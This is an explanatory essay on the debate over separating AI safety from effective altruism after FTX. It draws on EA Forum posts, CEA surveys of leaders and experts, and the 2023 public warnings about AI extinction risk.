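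Polls come closer to measuring belief. In April 2023, five months after the bankruptcy, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *US Public Opinion on AI Policy and Risk*, 51% supported a pause in AI research and 70% supported regulation, although few worried about AI from day to day. These figures do not show whether opinion had changed. The Pew Research Center's polls are better for tracking change because they repeated the same question. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, a month after FTX failed, to 52% in August 2023, and was still about 50% in 2025. Pew's question covers any concern about AI, including lost jobs and fake videos, so the answers need not reflect a fear of extinction.

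AI researchers' belief in the most extreme risk hardly changed. AI Impacts, a research group that EA donors have supported, surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences in mid-2022 and again in late 2023. Both times, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

Concern might still have risen faster without FTX, but the effect on the general public would have been tiny at most. If well under 1% of Americans had heard of EA and disliked it, a national poll would have moved by less than a percentage point even if all of them had dismissed AI risk for that reason. FTX could have had a larger effect on AI researchers, who were much more likely to know where the warnings came from, but ChatGPT's progress may have cancelled it out.

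## What was the case for separating AI safety from EA, and what was said against it?

By mid-2023 AI risk was a mainstream subject, while many effective altruists had lost trust in their movement's leaders. Several people within EA argued that AI safety should separate from it, but they often meant different things. AI safety could have its own name, premises, spokespeople, organisations or funding, and it could have some of these without the others.

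AI safety can separate from EA in its name, premises, spokespeople, organisations or funding, and the name can change without the others. *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023), a series of short posts on the EA Forum, gives the example of an Open Philanthropy team that changed its name from EA Community Growth (Longtermism) to GCR Capacity Building. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. Speakers separate AI safety from EA's premises when they warn an audience that AI could kill them and their children, without mentioning the trillions of people who might live later. Broadcasters give it a separate spokesperson when they interview the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead of the philosopher William MacAskill. MIT had separate organisations, an AI safety group and an EA group. The British government's AI taskforce had separate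 funding because taxpayers paid for it.

Few people or organisations were separate in all five respects. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, for example, has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Funding seems to have changed least. In late 2025, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the AI publication Transformer, reported that donors with ties to EA still dominated the field. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, alone had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

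### Limiting the damage from scandals

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had founded the EA Forum, drafted *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* in February 2023 and published it that September. He imagined asking a student whether she had heard of EA and being told it was the thing that gave away $1 billion before FTX stole $10 billion. A recruiter who only wants people to work on AI can avoid this conversation by talking about AI instead. Carey also hoped that effective altruists' reputations would become less tied together, so that one person's crime would reflect less on the others.

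Some distance between AI safety and EA could also protect EA. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, by the organiser who had worked with student groups at MIT, mentions that such groups pay their organisers, rent offices and hold workshops at large venues. This spending looks odd when a group presents itself as altruistic, but less odd in a technical field, and it embarrasses EA less if the group doesn't use EA's name.

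David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied to Carey that AI safety might not have a better reputation than EA. He said that FTX could have hurt longtermist work as much as EA or more, that AI safety had weaknesses of its own, and that if the new field kept the same leading figures and funders, outsiders might see it as a rebranded EA. Carey thought that simply renaming EA would be deceptive and would not repair its reputation for long.

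The Center for AI Safety's experience supports Moss. Its name does not mention effective altruism, and its statement on extinction risk did not depend on EA's ethics, but FTX's estate still pursued it in court because it had taken FTX's money. A new name might make more difference to Carey's imaginary student, who has heard of EA but has no reason to look up who paid for her AI safety course.

MacAskill later doubted that managing EA's reputation was worth the effort. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that after FTX, the people at the centre of EA decided what to say based on what was good for the brand, and that this mainly caused online discussion within the movement to decline. He thought EA would be controversial anyway, because the left disliked its links to billionaires, the right disliked a California AI safety bill, and many people in technology blamed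 EA for the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. He was writing about how EA presents itself, so an AI safety group could agree with him and still want to stay separate from EA to avoid the controversy.

### Fearing AI without accepting EA's ethics

Before FTX failed, people had already argued for separating the case for reducing existential risk from effective altruism's moral philosophy. In February 2022, the month the Future Fund opened, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda urged effective altruists to drop the moral philosophy from their introductions (Nanda, 2022, *Post 45*). He argued that two claims were enough: AI had at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, and engineered or natural diseases had at least a 0.1% chance. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% chance would mean about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today,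 which is terrible on almost any moral view. In the EA Forum version, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, he wrote that he didn't really identify as a longtermist and was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, but that this had basically no important implications for what he should do.

Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that later changed its name, reached a similar conclusion in a July 2022 memo, four months before FTX's bankruptcy. She published the memo with light edits in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). She asked her readers, mostly effective altruists worried about existential risk, to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had come to care about it, and to consider whether they would then choose to recruit others through charity evaluation and the ethics of the far future. Zabel thought they would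 more plausibly just tell people that the risks were large and close. She suspected that her readers overvalued the less direct approach because they had come to the cause that way themselves and liked the people they had met in the process.

An AI safety researcher named Vanessa commented that Zabel's argument applied to her. She had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, but she cared far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, and she was not a longtermist. To her, a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would be about as bad as extinction, since it would still kill almost everyone she knew.

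For a longtermist these two disasters differ enormously if the survivors could rebuild, because only extinction rules out all future generations. In November 2023 Barnes listed this difference among several things that a focus on catastrophes leaves out. Another is the quality of the future, since humanity might survive and still achieve only 1% of what it could. Someone who cares only about survival has little reason to work on that problem. A reader of Zabel complained that the simpler message could mislead recruits. People who joined to stop their families from dying might find that the movement took little interest in a nuclear war or pandemic that killed 90% of people.

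Barnes also questioned whether AI safety was the best cause for someone who cared only about present generations. He guessed that reducing the suffering of farmed animals would do more good, though he hadn't calculated this. Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project answered that his organisation's rough calculations favoured preventing global catastrophes even over a ten-year horizon, but they did not include animals.

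This disagreement matters much more to donors choosing between causes than to the public. A legislator can support safety tests for AI models without believing that AI safety is the best use of a dollar, so Nanda and Zabel had a strong case about how to persuade most people. Barnes's objections have more force for researchers and grantmakers, who have to choose between, for example, preventing extinction and protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. Zabel herself wrote that these two aims might one day conflict.

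### People who would never join EA

Zabel worried that EA's style was putting off capable people. Some found it too utilitarian or philosophical, and others didn't think of themselves as do-gooders. She noted that people uninterested in EA produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare, and expected that such people could also do a lot to reduce existential risk.

Religious and conservative people were one such group. A commenter on Scott Alexander's *Long-termism vs existential risk* (2022) warned that many Christians, Muslims and conservatives would not think a future of posthumans and ruling machines worth saving. The commenter suggested that effective altruists who wanted their help should talk instead about protecting the human world as it is.

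Separating the two might also have drawn in more senior and technical people. The MIT organiser found that graduate students and professors engaged much more with AI safety groups than with groups focused on EA or existential risk, partly because the content was closer to their own subjects. A commenter on the EA Forum met someone at EA's 2023 London conference who had taken an AI safety course but had not known the conference would cover the subject until somebody suggested going. People like this might have joined the field sooner if it had been easier to find from outside EA.

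Nick Laing, another commenter, doubted that fear of extinction would keep people committed for long. He expected many people to agree with the warning but few to devote their lives to it, and pointed out that lasting movements such as religions and the civil rights movement had deep philosophical foundations. He suggested that somebody test this by starting a group without drawing on effective altruists.

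Zabel's own main counterargument was that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA. In 2025, MacAskill made the stronger claim that people from EA tended to be far more useful, even within AI safety. He could not share many of his examples, so he quoted a list of influential people in the field who had written or commented on the EA Forum and seemed at least close to EA.

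The list is weak evidence. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on AI risk years before EA had a name, and posting on a forum is a very loose test of whether a movement shaped someone. The more basic problem is that for years EA groups did most of the recruiting and EA donors paid for much of it, so we would expect the field to be full of effective altruists whether or not other people would have done as well.

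People recruited mainly for their excitement about AI may go on to make it more capable rather than safer. Several readers of the MIT organiser's essay knew of people who had gone through AI safety programmes and then taken or applied for jobs doing so. One guessed that student groups added about one-twentieth as much capabilities work as safety research, and another would have been surprised if the share were that low. People recruited through EA faced the same temptation, and nobody had figures comparing the two groups.

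### What AI was doing to EA

MacAskill's call for separation came from concern for EA more than for AI safety. In 2023 a former president of Columbia University's EA group explained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* why he had left the movement. Three months after joining, he went to a conference in San Francisco and then a retreat, where almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause. He came home convinced, but later concluded he had been duped. Much the same then happened in a course he led. In the last week he asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI, and he steered them towards conferences and advanced courses. He did not follow up with the three who chose global health or climate change.

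If many organisers do this, a group will gradually fill with people who care about AI, even if nobody intends it. Members who prefer other causes drift away, and newcomers then see an apparent consensus. In a reply to the post, MacAskill said he had felt similar social pressure. He added that leading researchers were often less certain than the atmosphere suggested, and that most people at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that studied how to do the most good, were sceptical of existential risk from AI.

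MacAskill's best guess at a remedy was that AI safety was now big enough that "it should have its own movement, separate from EA". Global health and animal welfare already had movements that did not depend on EA, whereas AI safety had largely developed within it. He feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA", which he thought would be a major loss even though he wanted far more work on AI. The world would still need people asking how to do the most good if AI progress slowed, if AI safety attracted so much attention that it no longer needed EA's help, or if the case for it turned out to be wrong.

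Tom Barnes took up the idea that September in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. He tentatively preferred that AI safety grow within the AI and machine-learning communities, while EA grew in other causes and as its own movement. The philosopher Michael Plant compared EA to a university or a market, where people learn what their options are and then leave to pursue one. He thought AI safety would naturally form its own ecosystem, and that EA would still matter because new people would keep arriving to learn about their options.

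Another reader explained why EA might lose its global health members first. EA spent roughly $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. EA's share was well under 1%, so people who felt out of place at an EA conference full of AI researchers had plenty of other places to go. One of them had asked the organisers of an upcoming Boston conference whether it was worth attending. They expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health, which he was happy with, but he would have hesitated at about 5%.

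One reply to MacAskill strongly opposed moving AI safety out of EA. The commenter had come to prioritise AI by applying EA's principles, and thought it would be perverse for the movement to push away people who had done that. EA had also taken AI seriously long before most others, which the commenter counted as evidence that its methods worked. The commenter's remedy for bad student groups was to teach people to reason better.

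AI safety still crowded out EA after gaining its own institutions. In 2025 MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become an independent field, and that its student groups were often displacing EA groups. Separate groups still compete for the same students and organisers. EA's programmes grew that year, but MacAskill found its online discussion short of new ideas. He now wanted EA to leave much of AI safety to the new field but focus more on AI overall, by taking on problems that most AI safety groups neglected, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power.

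### Movements and professions

In January 2023, Josh Morrison was among the first to ask whether building the EA community did more harm than good. Morrison (2023) argued in *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* that FTX would probably not have existed without EA's institutions. If so, EA might have contributed to about $8 billion in losses. He said only that the harm plausibly outweighed the good.

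Carey tried to explain how EA could produce such a disaster, arguing that it attracted some people who would cheerfully harm others and that many members were too naive to spot them. In Carey's view, EA also promoted ideas that are useful in moderation but can justify recklessness, such as taking large risks, acting alone and breaking conventions for the greater good. Carey thought many effective altruists had seen an offshore exchange with lax governance as one more bold altruistic venture.

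He compared movements with medium-sized companies, which rarely turn into cults. A movement motivates its members through social pressure and attracts young idealists. They may travel far from home, attend intense retreats or depend on people they barely know, which predators can exploit. A company has rules about conflicts of interest and relationships with subordinates, and it usually doesn't excuse misconduct just because somebody shares its values.

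Carey therefore proposed a patchwork of professional fields in place of one movement. AI safety research, AI governance, global health and several others would each have their own community. Philanthropists would form another, and the heads of research groups would apply to them for money. People could move between fields and keep their friends, but they would not share a brand or identity. He did not propose winding EA down, since many members were not ready to let it go. He expected it to shrink or grow more slowly while the separate fields overtook it.

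His argument that EA had made fraud more likely was much less convincing. He estimated that EA had perhaps 10,000 members in a world of about ten billion people, or one person in a million, and had produced about a tenth of history's worst frauds. A fraud on that scale would then be about 100,000 times more likely to come from EA than from a random group of the same size. One reader objected that EA had produced one company-level fraud, and that its enormous size was largely luck. Another estimated that 1–2% of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator commit substantial fraud. A single case can't establish a rate, and ambitious people in finance are a fairer comparison than the world's population.

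FTX was itself a company, which weakens Carey's comparison with companies. He could reply that it lacked the controls of a normal one, and that people trusted Bankman-Fried too much because he belonged to the movement. But that is mainly an argument for better governance, which EA could adopt without breaking up. A commenter who knew the animal rights movement credited EA with removing bad actors there, partly because EA funders would support only organisations that followed certain employment practices. Moss similarly thought it might be harder to maintain a good culture across many fragmented fields than in one.

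The most serious objection, which Carey himself conceded, was that an AI safety community founded by effective altruists would probably inherit EA's problems. If its members believed that AI could kill everyone, they could justify reckless acts at least as easily as effective altruists could, and he thought some crimes, such as attacks on AI researchers, might become more likely. A new community would only offer a chance to start again with better habits.

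AI safety could also separate from EA and keep the same funders and friendships. Transformer reports that grantmakers, researchers and company staff in the field often work in the same few buildings, and that some live together or marry. It warns that people in such a small circle may mistake groupthink for truth. Separate names and organisations do little to prevent this when the same few people still decide which research to fund.

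### What separation could lose

Jelle Donders, commenting on Zabel's memo, worried that groups devoted to existential risk would become dogmatic. Effective altruists who chose AI by comparing causes can change course if the comparison changes. People who have only heard that AI is the most important problem have no such method, and no colleagues working on malaria or animal welfare to argue with. The MIT organiser had noticed a similar problem, writing that AI safety groups put less emphasis on careful reasoning. The Columbia post suggests that EA groups often failed to reason carefully too, so the difference may be smaller than Donders feared.

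Another reader of Zabel asked what would have happened if EA had simplified its message in the early 2010s, perhaps by telling people to donate to extremely effective charities and leaving out the harder ideas about evidence and expected value. The movement would probably have taken much longer to notice AI. By the same reasoning, teaching recruits only AI safety today could make it harder to find the next neglected problem.

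*The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) argues that AI safety itself may suffer. Organisations that want influence have good reasons to hire from outside EA and to work on modest, respectable questions, but they may never return to the risks they set out to reduce. The essay's author had met several people who had finished a popular introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. A reader listed several ways organisations could fail to return to those risks. An organisation can keep gathering influence until it is too late to use it, or new staff can slowly change its priorities while the original staff leave. Its people may also begin to seek status among politicians and journalists, who don't much admire concern about extinction.

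Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' web programme, wrote the fullest recent case for keeping AI safety connected to EA. She circulated it as a memo in September 2025, after 80,000 Hours had made AI its focus. Koehler argued that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI go well, so the work needed people who could think for themselves and change their plans. It also needed people who thought explicitly about morality, because common sense had been little tested on questions such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to build the most powerful AI. She added that people in the field face strong temptations from money, power and fashion, and that a moral community can help them resist by rewarding members for doing what is right even when it goes against their own interests.

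Koehler thought EA did this imperfectly, but better than the alternatives. In her view, the rationalists, a community concerned with clear thinking and centred on the forum LessWrong, cared more about accurate beliefs than about doing good. The professional AI safety field concentrated on practical work and on risks to humans, and she thought it poorly placed to ask whether an AI's interests should ever count against ours. She accepted that a new moral movement devoted to AI might be better in principle, but thought it would take time to build and would probably fail, whereas EA already existed and was close to what was needed.

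Koehler worked for an organisation that had spent over a decade recruiting through EA, so she had reasons to prefer the existing arrangement. She also admitted that she didn't know the other communities deeply. Bankman-Fried is a problem for her argument, because EA's explicit moral purpose did not keep him honest and may have made others trust him more. Her case is stronger for the people who decide what AI safety should aim at than for the much larger number who test models or draft regulations.

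Most advocates of separation wanted to keep EA's existing institutions. These had taken years to build, and a rival set would have had to share the same people and money. Zabel wanted a medium-sized shift of recruiting effort for a few years, and was unsure about starting a separate forum for existential risk, since a forum is only useful if most of the relevant people are on it. She was happier with new courses, books and events, which people could use without leaving EA.

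## What did EA leaders and AI safety experts think of separation in 2023?

In 2023 most EA leaders thought AI safety should recruit people without using EA's ideas, but they wanted to keep the name "effective altruism" and continue some of the work they did under it. In a small group of AI safety experts, most went further and thought EA organisations working on AI safety should drop the EA brand. The evidence comes from four small surveys that EA organisations ran among people they knew or could easily reach, so it is much better evidence about EA's leadership than about the AI safety field.

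### Keeping the name but using it less

In March 2023 Alexander Berger, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, invited seven people to discuss whether EA should do less recruiting in its own name and more for particular causes, such as AI safety. Three of them, including Claire Zabel, worked at Open Philanthropy. The others were William MacAskill, two people from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and one from 80,000 Hours. The group met only twice, partly because its members struggled to find disagreements that would change what anybody did. At the end all eight filled in an anonymous survey, mostly with off-the-cuff guesses, and *Update on cause area focus working group* (Stern, 2023) reported the results.

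On average, respondents rated the damage to the EA brand from FTX and related events at 4.5, on a scale where 0 meant no damage, 5 moderate and 10 catastrophic. All answers were between 3 and 6.

Most of them wanted to shift EA's recruiting towards specific causes while keeping some EA-framed recruiting. On a scale where 5 meant the current balance and 10 meant recruiting only for specific causes, one person answered 3 and the rest generally answered between 6 and 8. Several members worried about going too far and cutting programmes that had worked well.

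All eight opposed abandoning the term "effective altruism", and all wanted CEA to keep running its EA Global conferences. But seven thought it best to avoid big media campaigns for EA, at least for the foreseeable future.

The group also agreed that CEA should replace one of its three annual conferences with one about existential risk or AI. Stern thought they agreed mainly because CEA would learn from trying it, and he saw more disagreement about making the change permanent. Three members wanted every conference to be about a specific cause, while five did not. The group split three to five again over whether to rename the EA Forum, perhaps to "MoreGood".

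Six of the eight members thought that a significant fraction of EA outreach understated how much it was motivated by concern about existential risk, and that this was a problem. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on such risks, and two disagreed. One respondent later explained that they had leaned towards "no" because 80,000 Hours already seemed fairly open about it. A "no" could therefore mean that the person thought 80,000 Hours was already open enough, and one or two such answers matter in a group this small.

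Readers of Stern's post complained that many of the group's members were current or former trustees or senior staff of Effective Ventures, which the Charity Commission was then investigating, and that nobody represented animal welfare. A member of EA's New York organisation said that local organisers, who had met hundreds of newcomers, saw these questions very differently, and feared that EA would dismantle groups that had taken years to build and replace them with inexperienced new ones. Another reader asked whether a funder should lead a discussion about the movement's future at all.

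These are good reasons not to treat the answers as the opinion of EA as a whole, but they matter less for finding out what EA's most influential people thought. Stern said the group was not there to make decisions, but its members helped run the main funder and several of the organisations that would have to carry out any separation.

### AI safety without EA, but EA with AI safety

CEA surveyed a larger group that August, before the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting held near San Francisco in late September. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) described the roughly 40 attendees as key decision makers in EA community-building, though they would not make decisions as a group. Of the 45 people invited to respond, 41 did.

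Only four people failed to answer, so the results are a good record of what the invitees thought. But CEA drew up the guest list with advice from Zabel and James Snowden, both members of Berger's working group. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) lists all eight members of that group as attendees, so at least four of them must have answered this survey too. Where the two surveys agree, it is partly because some of the same people answered both.

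Invitees rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral. The standard deviation shows how widely their answers varied.

| Statement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 | 1.2 |
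| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| We should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| We should try to make some EA principles a core part of AI safety | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| We should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| All the main EA conferences should be about specific causes | 3.1 | 1.6 |

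An average of 5.4 lies between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and even the most popular statements had some opponents.

The leaders wanted a rather one-sided separation, in which students could join an AI safety group without hearing about EA, but EA groups would still tell their members about AI safety. This would help AI safety recruit people who had no interest in EA, but it would do little about MacAskill's fear that AI safety would take over EA. On average, the invitees thought 47% of the EA community's resources should go towards reducing existential risk from AI.

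The invitees were much less sure whether AI safety should also separate from EA's principles. The survey's example of a principle was scope sensitivity, the idea that helping a million people matters far more than helping a thousand. Some hoped EA could give the new field good habits, such as careful prioritisation. Others thought AI safety should not depend on EA's assumptions, or that treating the two as the same harmed both.

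One respondent thought EA should own its history, including the FTX scandal, and did not want people to move to AI safety for bad reasons, such as to escape from FTX. When CEA asked what mistakes the community might be making, three other invitees worried that it was learning too little from FTX, and three worried that it was overreacting to setbacks like FTX.

The 41 invitees' views may also not have been fully independent of each other. In a separate anonymous survey, 23 of them rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on priorities. The average was 4.4 on a scale where 7 meant total deference, compared with 2.1 for CEA. If Open Philanthropy favoured cause-specific recruiting, as most of Berger's group did, the organisations it funded had a practical reason to favour it too.

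The leaders' views seem to have been fairly stable. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, put the same AI safety statements to 25 attendees of the next year's forum. The attendees again agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA. The only statistically significant change was a fall of over a point in support for promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas. But with so few people, only a large change would have been significant, and the guest list differed from the previous year's. Solar (2024), in *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, describes how CEA had built the 2024 meeting around EA's brand and funding.

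### Should EA organisations drop the brand?

CEA also wanted to know what people in AI safety thought. Justen, Base and Li (2023) sent their *AI safety field-building survey* to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and GovAI, a research centre for AI policy. Nineteen replied, all of them concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. This is compatible with the view of the working group, which opposed giving up the term "effective altruism" altogether. An expert could easily think that a charity promoting effective altruism should have EA in its name but that a charity running AI safety courses should not.

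Most of the experts nevertheless thought that engaging with EA, for example by attending its conferences or being active in a student group, generally improved people's AI safety work. The average answer was 4.9, probably on a seven-point scale like the forum survey's, so they thought the benefit was fairly modest. Only 14 people answered. About five credited EA with teaching people to reason well, take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Others mentioned its cultish associations, or said that it steered promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

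These experts may have valued EA's ideas while thinking that its name put other people off. But when CEA asked how people outside EA who did important AI safety work saw the movement, the 13 answers were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral. These second-hand impressions hardly suggest that the name was hated, though an organisation might still prefer to avoid one that some of its likely colleagues dislike.

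A majority also supported separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities. The experts were unsure about having separate groups at the top 100, or separate AI safety offices in cities where EA was already strong. Two experts were happy with what CEA and 80,000 Hours were doing for the field, provided these organisations did not tie AI safety too closely to EA.

Of the 19, 11 worked on governance and 11 on technical research, including three who did both. Those in governance agreed much more strongly than the technical researchers that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA. This makes sense, because a policy usually needs support from officials and legislators, while a research team can get a lot done with a few like-minded colleagues.

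The statement about dropping the EA brand was among the three that technical people felt most strongly about, but it was not in the governance people's top three. We might expect the opposite if the EA name did most harm in policy circles, as some effective altruists believed. These rankings only show which statements each group felt most strongly about, so they don't show that governance people liked the brand better. One or two different answers could also have changed the order, and Justen and colleagues warned that the differences between the groups might not mean much.

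Even the overall majority is uncertain. A majority of the 19 experts who replied can be as few as ten people, and another 35 received the survey but did not reply. A margin of error would be misleading because CEA did not choose the experts at random. It mostly asked people its staff knew well, and probably missed many researchers who kept away from EA. Those researchers were among the people separation was supposed to attract.

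This selection probably made the view that EA improves AI safety work more common among respondents than in the field as a whole, since people who get on well with CEA are more likely to hold it. Selection is a less likely explanation for the majority in favor of dropping the brand, since we would expect CEA's acquaintances to be relatively fond of it.

### What other members said

CEA also invited anyone who read its announcement of the forum to fill in a similar survey, and 36 people did so in September. Michel Justen, one of the organisers, thought the results were probably not representative of EA, and later wished that CEA had publicised the survey more. The respondents had found the post and cared enough to answer, so they were probably more involved in EA's internal debates than most members.

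When CEA asked how EA should evolve as AI safety became more prominent, seven people wanted to keep the two distinct. Four wanted separate infrastructure, such as an AI safety equivalent of CEA. Five feared that a close association with EA would make the public more sceptical of AI safety and hinder work with others, for example on policy. But some thought AI safety was a cause like any other in EA and needed no special treatment.

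The questions were open-ended, so respondents who did not mention separation may still have had an opinion about it. The organisers often used language models to summarise the answers, which makes the exact counts a little less reliable.

Members seem to have been slightly less keen than the leaders invited to the forum on building particular fields instead of EA. Members averaged 4.1 and the leaders 4.7, but with groups this small the gap could be due to chance.

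Some members were also wary of using animal welfare as a model. The leaders had agreed that AI safety should, like animal welfare, include many more people from outside EA. But these members pointed out that animal advocates inside and outside EA had come into conflict and might no longer trust each other. They feared that the same could happen in AI safety as it grew.

### FTX or ChatGPT?

FTX was only one reason for these discussions. Stern also cited rapid progress in AI and wider acceptance of concerns about AI risk, and CEA gave similar reasons for holding its forum. None of the surveys asked people how much each reason had influenced their answers.

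One reader of Stern's post had already proposed building a separate AI safety movement before FTX failed, and thought the scandal mattered little compared with the growing interest in AI. The reader argued that AI safety would grow more slowly if it was "hidden behind donating 10% and going vegan", and that EA would become overcrowded with people who had nowhere else to discuss AI.

Most of the answers fit this explanation better than a wish to escape the FTX scandal. Including many more people from outside EA would have made sense even if FTX had been an honest company, because there were many more of them to include after ChatGPT. Zabel's memo also predated the bankruptcy. The leaders thought the damage to EA's brand was slightly less than moderate, which would be a weak reason to reorganise a movement.

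The FTX collapse probably made the leaders more cautious about publicity. Three months before it, MacAskill was promoting his book with a large media campaign.

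## Who could speak for AI risk without speaking for EA?

While EA's leaders were agreeing to avoid big media campaigns, other people made the public case about AI risk. The best-known warnings of 2023 came in an open letter and a one-sentence statement, and from two eminent computer scientists, a few small protest groups and the British government. None of these warnings used EA's name or relied on longtermism, but they differed widely in who spoke, which organisation backed the speaker and who paid for it.

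Most people can't check an argument about what a future AI system will do, so they consider whether the speaker understands the subject and whether the speaker gains anything by raising the alarm. After FTX, the second question could be a problem even for an effective altruist with a spotless record, but it wasn't for a scientist or an official from outside the movement.

Independent voices also count for more as evidence. An expert who came to share the worry about AI after ignoring it for years adds more than ten people who learned it from the same reading course, because their agreement adds little to the opinion of whoever designed the course.

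### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for a six-month pause in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Within days they included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors.

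*FLI open letter*, an EA Forum post that reproduced the letter, lists some of the famous signatories, such as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Most of them brought attention rather than expertise, which came from Bengio, Russell and other researchers. Someone leaked the letter before FLI was ready, and people maliciously added false names. Some of the real signatories agreed with only part of the letter.

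The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not depend on EA's main donors. Jaan Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded it in 2014, and since 2021 it has funded itself from an endowment given by Vitalik Buterin. His gift was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while Open Philanthropy had given FLI about $1.9 million in total. FLI denies any affiliation with EA or longtermism in the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* on its current website. It adds that Tallinn is the only donor with a say in its decisions, because he sits on its board.

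Tallinn is therefore FLI's closest link to EA. He has funded many organisations in EA circles, including Lightcone, but he became worried about AI by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, before EA had a name. FLI could have published the letter even if Open Philanthropy had strongly objected, which is probably the best practical test of its independence.

Musk caused a different problem. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported at the time that his foundation was a major donor to FLI. In July, less than four months after signing the letter, he launched an AI company, xAI. This gave people a decent reason, unrelated to EA, to suspect that he wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up.

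### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the harm AI might do. He, Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton's worry came largely from that work. Copies of a digital model can almost instantly share what each has learned, which brains can't do, and he had concluded that machines might surpass people much sooner than he had thought.

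Hinton was about as independent of EA as an advocate on AI risk could be. He did not need its money, organisations or moral philosophy. He was 75 and already wealthy, so he gave up fairly little by resigning, but he was also casting doubt on his life's work. Winning a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 made him even harder to dismiss as a member of a movement.

But eminent scientists disagreed about the risk, so listeners who only wanted a famous expert from outside EA could find one on either side. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had no more to do with EA than Hinton did, and he thought the fear of extinction was badly mistaken. He worked for a company that wanted to keep building AI, whereas Hinton had left such a company by May.

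Bengio's public position changed more than his part in the FLI letter suggests. He has said that he read Russell's book on the danger of AI years earlier without taking it to heart, and that ChatGPT changed his mind. He got the idea partly from others, but he judged it as someone who knew the technology well and had not been persuaded before.

Bengio's funding is a little more complicated than Hinton's. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute, Mila, $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017. That grant probably doesn't explain his views, since he began warning about AI risk about six years later and Mila had much larger funders. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI, with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and FLI, among others. He had been giving warnings for two years by then, so the donors were backing a view he already held, although LawZero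 now has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

Yudkowsky also reached a large audience that spring through a TIME article and a series of podcasts, but he was much closer to EA circles and wanted far more than a six-month pause.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took nearly the opposite approach to FLI's. Its 22-word statement of 30 May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, told the New York Times that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

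More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction risk from AI by the day it was published, and more than 500 had signed by later that year. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, people who wrote the standard textbooks on three branches of AI, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A former president of Estonia also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

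Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such worries only in private. If he was right, it mostly revealed opinions that people already held, which EA funding would not explain. The company heads may have had other motives, since warning about extinction also advertises how powerful their products might become. That suspicion applies much less to the academics, who were most of the signatories.

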